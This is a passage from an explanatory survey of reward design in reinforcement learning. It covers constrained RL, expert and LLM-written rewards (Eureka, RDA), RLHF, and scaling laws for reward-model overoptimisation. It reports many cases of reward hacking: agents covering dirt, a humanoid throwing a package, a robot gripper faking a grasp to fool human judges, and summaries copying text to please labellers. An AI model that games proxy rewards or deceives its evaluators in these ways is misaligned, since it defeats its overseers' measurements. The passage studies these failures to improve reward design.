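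Osei then added a penalty of 2 for every covered square and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt. In the invented example, each covered square now earns $1 - 2 = -1$, so covering returns −2.76, which is less than delivery returns. The trained agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Its recorded cost of 1 implies that it ended the episode still carrying a third unit, although Osei says the policy does not abandon dirt.

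The penalty doesn't fully explain the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent drifted back towards its old results even with the penalty. Osei used a single layout and reported one final run per agent.

The study also includes a short proof that, in every episode,

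$$\text{gain in sensor count} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

because the robot must cover, deliver or abandon any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view. If a program limited the cost to $K$ events per episode, deliveries could therefore fall short of the sensor's gain by at most $K$. Osei did not test such a limit. The equation also makes the cure less surprising, because subtracting the cost once from the sensor's gain leaves exactly the true reward. A designer who can detect every covered square and every abandoned load has already supplied the information that was missing from the proxy.

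### What constraints cost

Osei's penalty has a fixed weight that someone must choose. Constrained reinforcement learning normally sets a limit and adjusts the weight automatically. The agent maximises its main return subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$, where $J_C$ measures how much of some unwanted behaviour occurs and $d$ is the permitted amount. The program subtracts $\lambda$ times the unwanted behaviour from the reward, and after each round of training it updates

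$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\}$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. If the limit is 1% of the time and the agent breaks the rule 5% of the time, the penalty grows. Once the agent is below the limit, the penalty shrinks and the main task matters more again.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can be easier than choosing weights by hand. At the game company Ubisoft, they trained a character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. They first tried seven fixed weights for each requirement. When the marker was the only requirement, every weight satisfied it, and many of the agents also navigated well. Only two of the 49 combinations worked for two requirements, and none of the 343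 worked for all three.

They then wrote each requirement as a yes-or-no event with a permitted frequency, such as "in lava, at most 1% of the time". A designer can choose that number without knowing the scale of the other rewards. This works when a program can recognise the event and someone can say how often it is acceptable, which is much harder for a requirement such as "drive considerately". Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only replace the difficulty of designing a reward with that of specifying the constraints.

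Constraints can also keep an agent from learning its task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five at once, the agent obeyed them all but failed to navigate. It succeeded after they added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes and allowed that requirement's multiplier to strengthen the main reward. An impossible requirement, never touching the ground, made its multiplier grow until training collapsed, so they also had to bound the multipliers. The limits apply only on average, so even a successfully trained agent may break a rule in a particular episode, and an agent that is still learning may break it often.

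*IR$^3$* (2026) applies a similar adjustable multiplier to language models. It limits a learned estimate of how much of the model's reward comes from hacking, but that estimate is itself a proxy and may be wrong.

A designer could require the boat to finish 95% of its races, but the agent could meet this requirement by circling the lagoon for most of the allowed time and then heading for the finish. Requiring a fast finish would prevent that, but finishing fast is the goal of the race, so the designer could have rewarded it in the first place.

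## Rewards written by experts and by language models

After OpenAI's researchers saw their boat circling, they could change its reward and train it again. Most reward functions are designed by this kind of trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

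### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. Most were graduate students who had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent on Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

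The reward consisted of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The values [0, 0, 1, 1] match the task's score, and every available algorithm could learn from them. Even so, 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties. For 53%, the best policy under their reward was not the best policy for the task, at least when the food and water were in opposite corners.

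One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that thirst was worse than hunger, and that both together were worst. The resulting reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The ranking sounds sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there before it becomes thirsty. It eats for about ten steps, then walks back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns

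$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$$

over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns at least 0.17 per step, even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time. Most participants (83%) judged in this way how good each situation was by itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

Many also tuned the reward to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that beat their final choice under at least one algorithm. The required margin was only 20,000 steps without hunger out of a possible million, but some differences were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and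 submitted one that scored 1,031.

In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple learner did with each, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on 107 of the participants' rewards, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, another standard algorithm. Each score was an average of only ten runs, so chance explains some of the differences, but the most extreme ones held up in further runs. If a researcher tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with another, the comparison is biased.

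### Driving rewards that accept a crash

Published rewards have similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studies ten of them closely. It proposes eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

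| Check | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 rewarded habits such as keeping to the middle of the lane; none of the eight of these studied closely discussed a safety guarantee |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
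| Can an agent learn a loophole? | No blatant cases |
| Does it leave out an important outcome? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where the authors described the process |
| Does the paper describe the task completely? | Only 1 of 10 did |

To measure risk, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving earned no more than staying parked. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

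$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a car's reward is 0 for staying parked, 1 for each kilometre driven and −50 for a crash. A successful 10 km trip earns 10, and a crash halfway leaves the car with 5 − 50 = −45. Driving and parking earn the same on average when there are 4.5 successful trips for every crash, or one crash every 50 km. A car that crashes every 60 km therefore earns more than one that stays parked. If the penalty were less than 5, even a car that crashed halfway through every trip would earn more than a parked one.

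Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable even if its crash rate were 2,000 times the review's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road safety is irrelevant. Mild penalties also have a practical purpose, because an untrained agent that is penalized too heavily for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

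*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general method for validating driving rewards. It describes some of the eight checks as hard to apply by hand. In a task as complex as driving, for example, a person can't practically work out every unwanted behaviour that a reward might encourage.

### Eureka: trial and error by program

Language models made it possible to automate this process. Early methods gave them a limited role. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes one in which the model scored the agent's behaviour directly, and another in which it only set parameters in a reward template that people had prepared. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the entire reward function as a Python program. Their system works as follows:

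1. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the code that defines the environment's variables, without any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
3. The system trains an agent on each program that runs.
4. It scores each agent with a fitness function, a separate measure of success at the task.
5. It returns the best program to GPT-4, along with the fitness score and the value of each part of the reward at intervals during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

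Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task, so it tries up to 400 programs. The values in step 5 help GPT-4 identify which part of a reward to change. If one part's value stays flat throughout training, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace that part. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, average performance on a set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

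A published example, for a robot hand that has to turn an object, shows how the code changes. The first version gave the hand more reward when its fingertips were further from the object, apparently a sign error. A later version used $e^{-10d}$ instead, where $d$ is the distance, so the reward is highest at contact. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

$$\text{penalty} = e^{-5(v-0.5)} \quad \text{when the speed } v \text{ is above } 0.5$$

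This penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks to 8% of that size at twice the threshold speed. It therefore discourages moderate spinning much more than fast spinning, contrary to its name. Such a mistake can go uncorrected because Eureka selects programs by fitness score, and nobody has to check what each line means.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other.

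The training settings in the comparison favored the human-written rewards, but Eureka made hundreds of attempts and chose its rewards using the same fitness function that decided the comparison. Ma and colleagues also tested all the rewards for a task with one algorithm and one group of settings, so the results don't show whether Eureka's rewards depend on the algorithm as much as the students' rewards did.

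People and language models may have complementary strengths. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward, the resulting reward beat both the human-written one and the one Eureka found without it on every task they tried. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

Eureka's search needs fast simulation. At 400 programs per task, 29 tasks require up to 11,600 training runs, which is feasible only because the simulator speeds up training by as much as a thousand times. The search also needs a trusted fitness function, which can also be wrong. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and gave GPT-4 written comments in place of the fitness score. The resulting agent ran slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred its steadier gait to the gait of the agent trained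 on Eureka's best reward.

### Throwing the package

A policy can pass a simple success test while doing something worse than walking awkwardly. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka with a newer model, GPT-5, on a task in which a humanoid had to stand behind a package and push it to a target without losing contact. Eureka's humanoid threw the package instead, which the task's success test allows because it doesn't check how the package reaches the target.

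The Reward Design Agent (RDA) splits an instruction into subtasks. GPT-5 looks at the reward values and images from each trained agent's attempts, then scores every subtask as a failure, a partial success or a success. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses GPT-5's explanations to revise it.

In one run, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. It always reached the target, but followed the instruction poorly. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0, the humanoid earns nothing for pushing with one hand, whereas the average of the two values would be 0.45. Over several rounds, the alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour follows the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

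| Tasks | Measure | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 90% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 42% | 52% | 5% |

The paper's results for the human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks are inconsistent. It gives 0.25 and 8% elsewhere, but these rewards rank last with either set of figures. The images seem to matter most. In a test on two of the tasks, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

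The alignment scores also came from a language model, GPT-4.1, which rated videos of the final agents on a five-point scale. The results include no human ratings. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company and may overlook the same faults, so the size of RDA's advantage is uncertain, although throwing the package was clearly a fault. People still have to write an instruction that mentions everything they care about, because throwing the package would have been a fair solution if the instruction had said only "move the package to the target".

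RDA also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. With one candidate per round instead of eight, success on the two test tasks fell from 100% to 20%. On a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

### Debugging a sparse task

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tries to design each reward with at most four calls to a language model. Most of its tasks are small grid worlds with sparse rewards. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles to collect the reward and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

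To catch such mistakes, the method trains an agent for 500 episodes and applies simple rules to the results. For instance, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model can revise the reward up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

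| Task | No added reward | Language model, one attempt | Language model, with revisions | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

On the last two tasks, agents did best with no added reward. Even on the first two, it's unclear how much the revisions helped, because the revision prompts included a list of common mistakes that the one-attempt prompt lacked. A second test removed this difference by including the same list and a full description of the environment in both prompts, using three language models on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Revision raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 84% to almost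 100% with Claude Opus 5 but fell from 52% to 47% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A simple search that kept whichever reward worked best, using the same number of calls and episodes, did about as well as the warnings.

In DoorKey, the paper trained agents on every combination of five model-written reward programs and five random seeds, and attributed about 96% of the variation in success to the program. This suggests that when a generated reward fails there, a designer should try a different program before retraining with another seed.

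The warnings can also do harm. Simulated running tasks reward the agent for speed and have no separate definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The rule therefore flagged reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the original reward gave a return of 882 and the revised one gave 525, with the same total number of training episodes. A person still has to decide what counts as success, whether the warning rules suit the task, and which facts about the environment the reward program can use.

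### Designing a reward without running the environment

All these systems test a reward by training agents on it, which may be too slow or dangerous outside a simulator. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) instead uses comparisons between imagined outcomes. In its method, EARS, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. Together they choose a few measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition, and guess the likely range of each. The reward is a weighted sum of these features.

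To find the weights, the program draws random totals for the features and asks a judge which of two outcomes is better. Suppose one outcome has 10 critical cases and 4 weeks of strict lockdown, and the other has 20 cases and 1 week. If the judge prefers the first, ten cases must count for more than three weeks of lockdown. The program then looks for a pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still possible. Each pair differs in at most two features, to make the choice easier.

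Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the COVID, glucose and traffic environments that Pan and colleagues had used, with two "true" rewards for each. They compared how the learned and true rewards ranked 500 episodes, again on a scale where 1 means the same order. In the most practical version, a language model acted as the judge, using a written description of the goals. On a glucose reward that put health first, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote a reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. Direct writing scored 0.21 with a much more detailed description based on the true reward's code. But on a traffic reward for speed alone, the two methods scored 0.95 and 0.94, and EARS did worse than direct writing on a traffic reward that also covered safe distances.

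These scores are averages of only three runs, and they don't show how an agent trained on the learned reward would behave. The 500 episodes came from agents being trained on the true reward. An agent trained on the learned reward might find behaviour that appears in none of them, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a proxy that ranks familiar behaviour correctly can still fail on new behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train an agent on the learned reward to test this, because training in these environments takes a lot of compute.

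EARS also leaves open how well people could judge the outcomes. In another version of the experiment, a simulated judge based on the true reward answered 1,000 questions, or 2,000 when its answers were noisy, which would be a heavy workload for a doctor. Because the program draws each feature separately, some of the imagined outcomes could never happen, such as a hospital full of critical patients during an outbreak with no infections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say a study with experts is needed to find out whether people can compare such outcomes meaningfully.

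## Rewards learned from human judgement, from a simulated backflip to GPT-4o

EARS uses comparisons between imagined outcomes, whereas an older method asks people to compare examples of an agent's real behaviour. A neural network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. The method suits tasks where people can easily recognise good behaviour but would struggle to define it in code.

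### Nine hundred choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The robot began with random movements. From time to time, the program showed a person two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and the person chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

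Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and trains on the reward model's current predictions.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, and a person says which is better or that they are equally good.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.

To connect scores with choices, the method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

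$$P(A) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives a 73% probability that the person will choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Choosing B also moves the scores nearly three times as much, because the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip that was not chosen. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard range before the agent used them.

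People sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better, but the formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of choices are random. The predicted probability becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which is 71% in the example and never exceeds 95%.

They also tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human choices per task, it nearly matched ordinary training on eight simulated robot tasks, although each result came from a single run. When a program made the choices according to the true reward, training on 1,400 of them worked slightly better than training on the true reward itself. The learned reward may have been better shaped, since it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Human choices also worked better than the game's score in Enduro, a racing game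 in which an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car. People tended to prefer any progress toward passing one. In Qbert, however, an agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

The reward model has to keep learning while the agent does. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start, the agent moved on to behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on. Some agents trained this way in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long rallies. Fresh comparisons can correct such a mistake, but only if people judge the new behaviour correctly. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers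 added lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

### A penalty for drifting

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Each episode is one piece of text, which the reward model scores as a whole. People read an excerpt from a book and chose the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the new model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was happy text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

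The reward model had learned only from text similar to what the original model wrote, so its scores could not be trusted far from there. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score $r$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\rho$ the starting model and $\pi$ the policy in training. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value they used for summaries of news articles, the answer's reward falls by 0.46. For comparison, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's own text. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

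The penalty also discourages the policy from narrowing to a few answers. In the story task, it kept the text coherent and on topic, while people judged only the style. How tightly it holds the policy depends on $\beta$, because the best policy under the penalised reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000, so a policy under this penalty can still exploit errors in the scores to a large extent.

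The penalty also can't correct errors in what people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise as well, using 60,000 choices. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for posts on Reddit, a discussion site, and 98% of the time for news articles. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying does keep a summary accurate, and the researchers found no unsupported statements in 55 of the 60 summaries they checked. But they hadn't told the hired judges to penalise copying, and they suspected that some used copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

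Human judgements of text are also noisy. When choosing the happiest of four continuations, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Later summaries were much better but had a similar fault. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human choices outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models ended up writing to the maximum length.

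### When a higher score means a worse answer

Measuring how far a policy can safely optimise a learned score would take far more human judgements than researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then trained policies to raise the proxies' scores and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

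Gao and colleagues optimised for the proxy score using ordinary PPO training and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They call this overoptimisation.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

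$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data and have nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the drift penalty. For best-of-$n$, the divergence depends only on $n$:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With invented constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ gold score peaks at 1.25, when $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16, and choosing from about 200 billion is no better than taking the first answer. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

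Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small $d$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning diverges much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ does for the same gain, so the divergence can't be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimised.

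The paper illustrates what the proxy rewards with a question about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers from the policy was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold model. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and it scored the pothole above the sponge. Results vary a lot from question to question, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

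Part of the shortfall comes from random errors in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then the expected true reward of an answer with proxy score $c$ is

$$c \times \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 is really worth 1 on average. Noise of this kind makes high proxy scores too high, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so the noise doesn't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and go on rewarding length when it no longer helps.

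Larger reward models led to higher peak gold scores, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, whereas four passes through the same small set made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

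The drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated, but did not test, the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues had done. If the constants stay the same and the policy covers its total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$.

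Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much more comparisons can buy

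Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

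where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among them. Picking the best of many random draws has sharply diminishing returns. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it.

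The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is too small, the policy can't use all the information in the comparisons. If $K$ is much larger than $\log(pM)$, the extra drift can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. The permitted drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, but $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. The predicted curve fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. Gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse in every test. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and used no human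 judgements or policy training.

### Correct rankings, slow learning

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers it ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this spread with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the policy. It measures how strong the reward signal is for that policy.

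Suppose a policy gives two answers to a question, each half the time, and the first answer is better. Reward model A scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Reward model B scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have an accuracy of 100%, but the reward variance is 0.0001 under A and 0.16 under B. If $p$ is the probability of the better answer and a logistic function computes it from a single number, the policy gradient is

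$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

which is 0.005 under A and 0.2 under B. One step of size 1 raises the probability of the better answer to 50.1% under A and to 55.0% under B.

Multiplying A's scores by 40 would remove this difference, since it multiplies the gap by 40 and the variance by 1,600. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. However, rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers or the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose A scores gibberish that the policy never writes at −1. If a researcher sets the scale using a broad set of answers that includes this gibberish, the policy's two real answers will still be only about 1% of the full range apart. Rescaling also multiplies A's errors, so an error of 0.02 becomes 0.8, which is enough to cancel the whole gap. If the drift penalty stays the same, multiplying the reward by 40 has the same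 effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty's weight by 40.

GRPO, the common method that uses a group's average reward as the baseline, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which automatically rescales the rewards. With one of each answer in the group, the better answer would get +1 and the worse one −1 under either reward model. A would then work as well as B for training if its small gap is real, but a gap that is only noise would get the same weight.

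Razin and colleagues proved that, under plain policy gradient training with exact gradients, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. A variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved, for a simplified policy that stores one number per answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model can still work well if it scores one very good answer much higher than all the others.

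To test whether this matters in practice, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using several reward models. Another reward model supplied the "true" reward. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on a public data set |
|---|---|---|---|
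| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from the public data set | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a learned reward worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public data set. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of reward models and the figure depends partly on including one that the researchers had deliberately weakened. With longer training, the true reward stopped improving sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

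A separate experiment used four public reward models with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, a common test of accuracy. Which one worked best depended on the language model being trained. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but its rankings were too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. Best-of-$n$ sampling has no such trade-off because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

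### Judges that reason, and policies that fool them

Developers now often use a general language model as the judge. *OSReward* (2026), a test for judges of AI agents that operate computers, compares 27 models that can read both text and images. Each judge is given the last five states of an attempt, along with the agent's reasoning and actions, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. The test reports the share of real successes and the share of real failures that the judge correctly identifies, then averages the two. Successes and failures are split 43 to 57, so a judge that always answered "failure" would be right 57% of the time but would average only 50%. The separate figures are useful for training because a judge that is too strict makes the reward sparser, while one that is too lenient rewards failed attempts.

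A judge that does well on tests may still be a poor source of rewards for training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a newer gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to imitate it. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers measured the smaller judges' agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect.

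| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with marking guides | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

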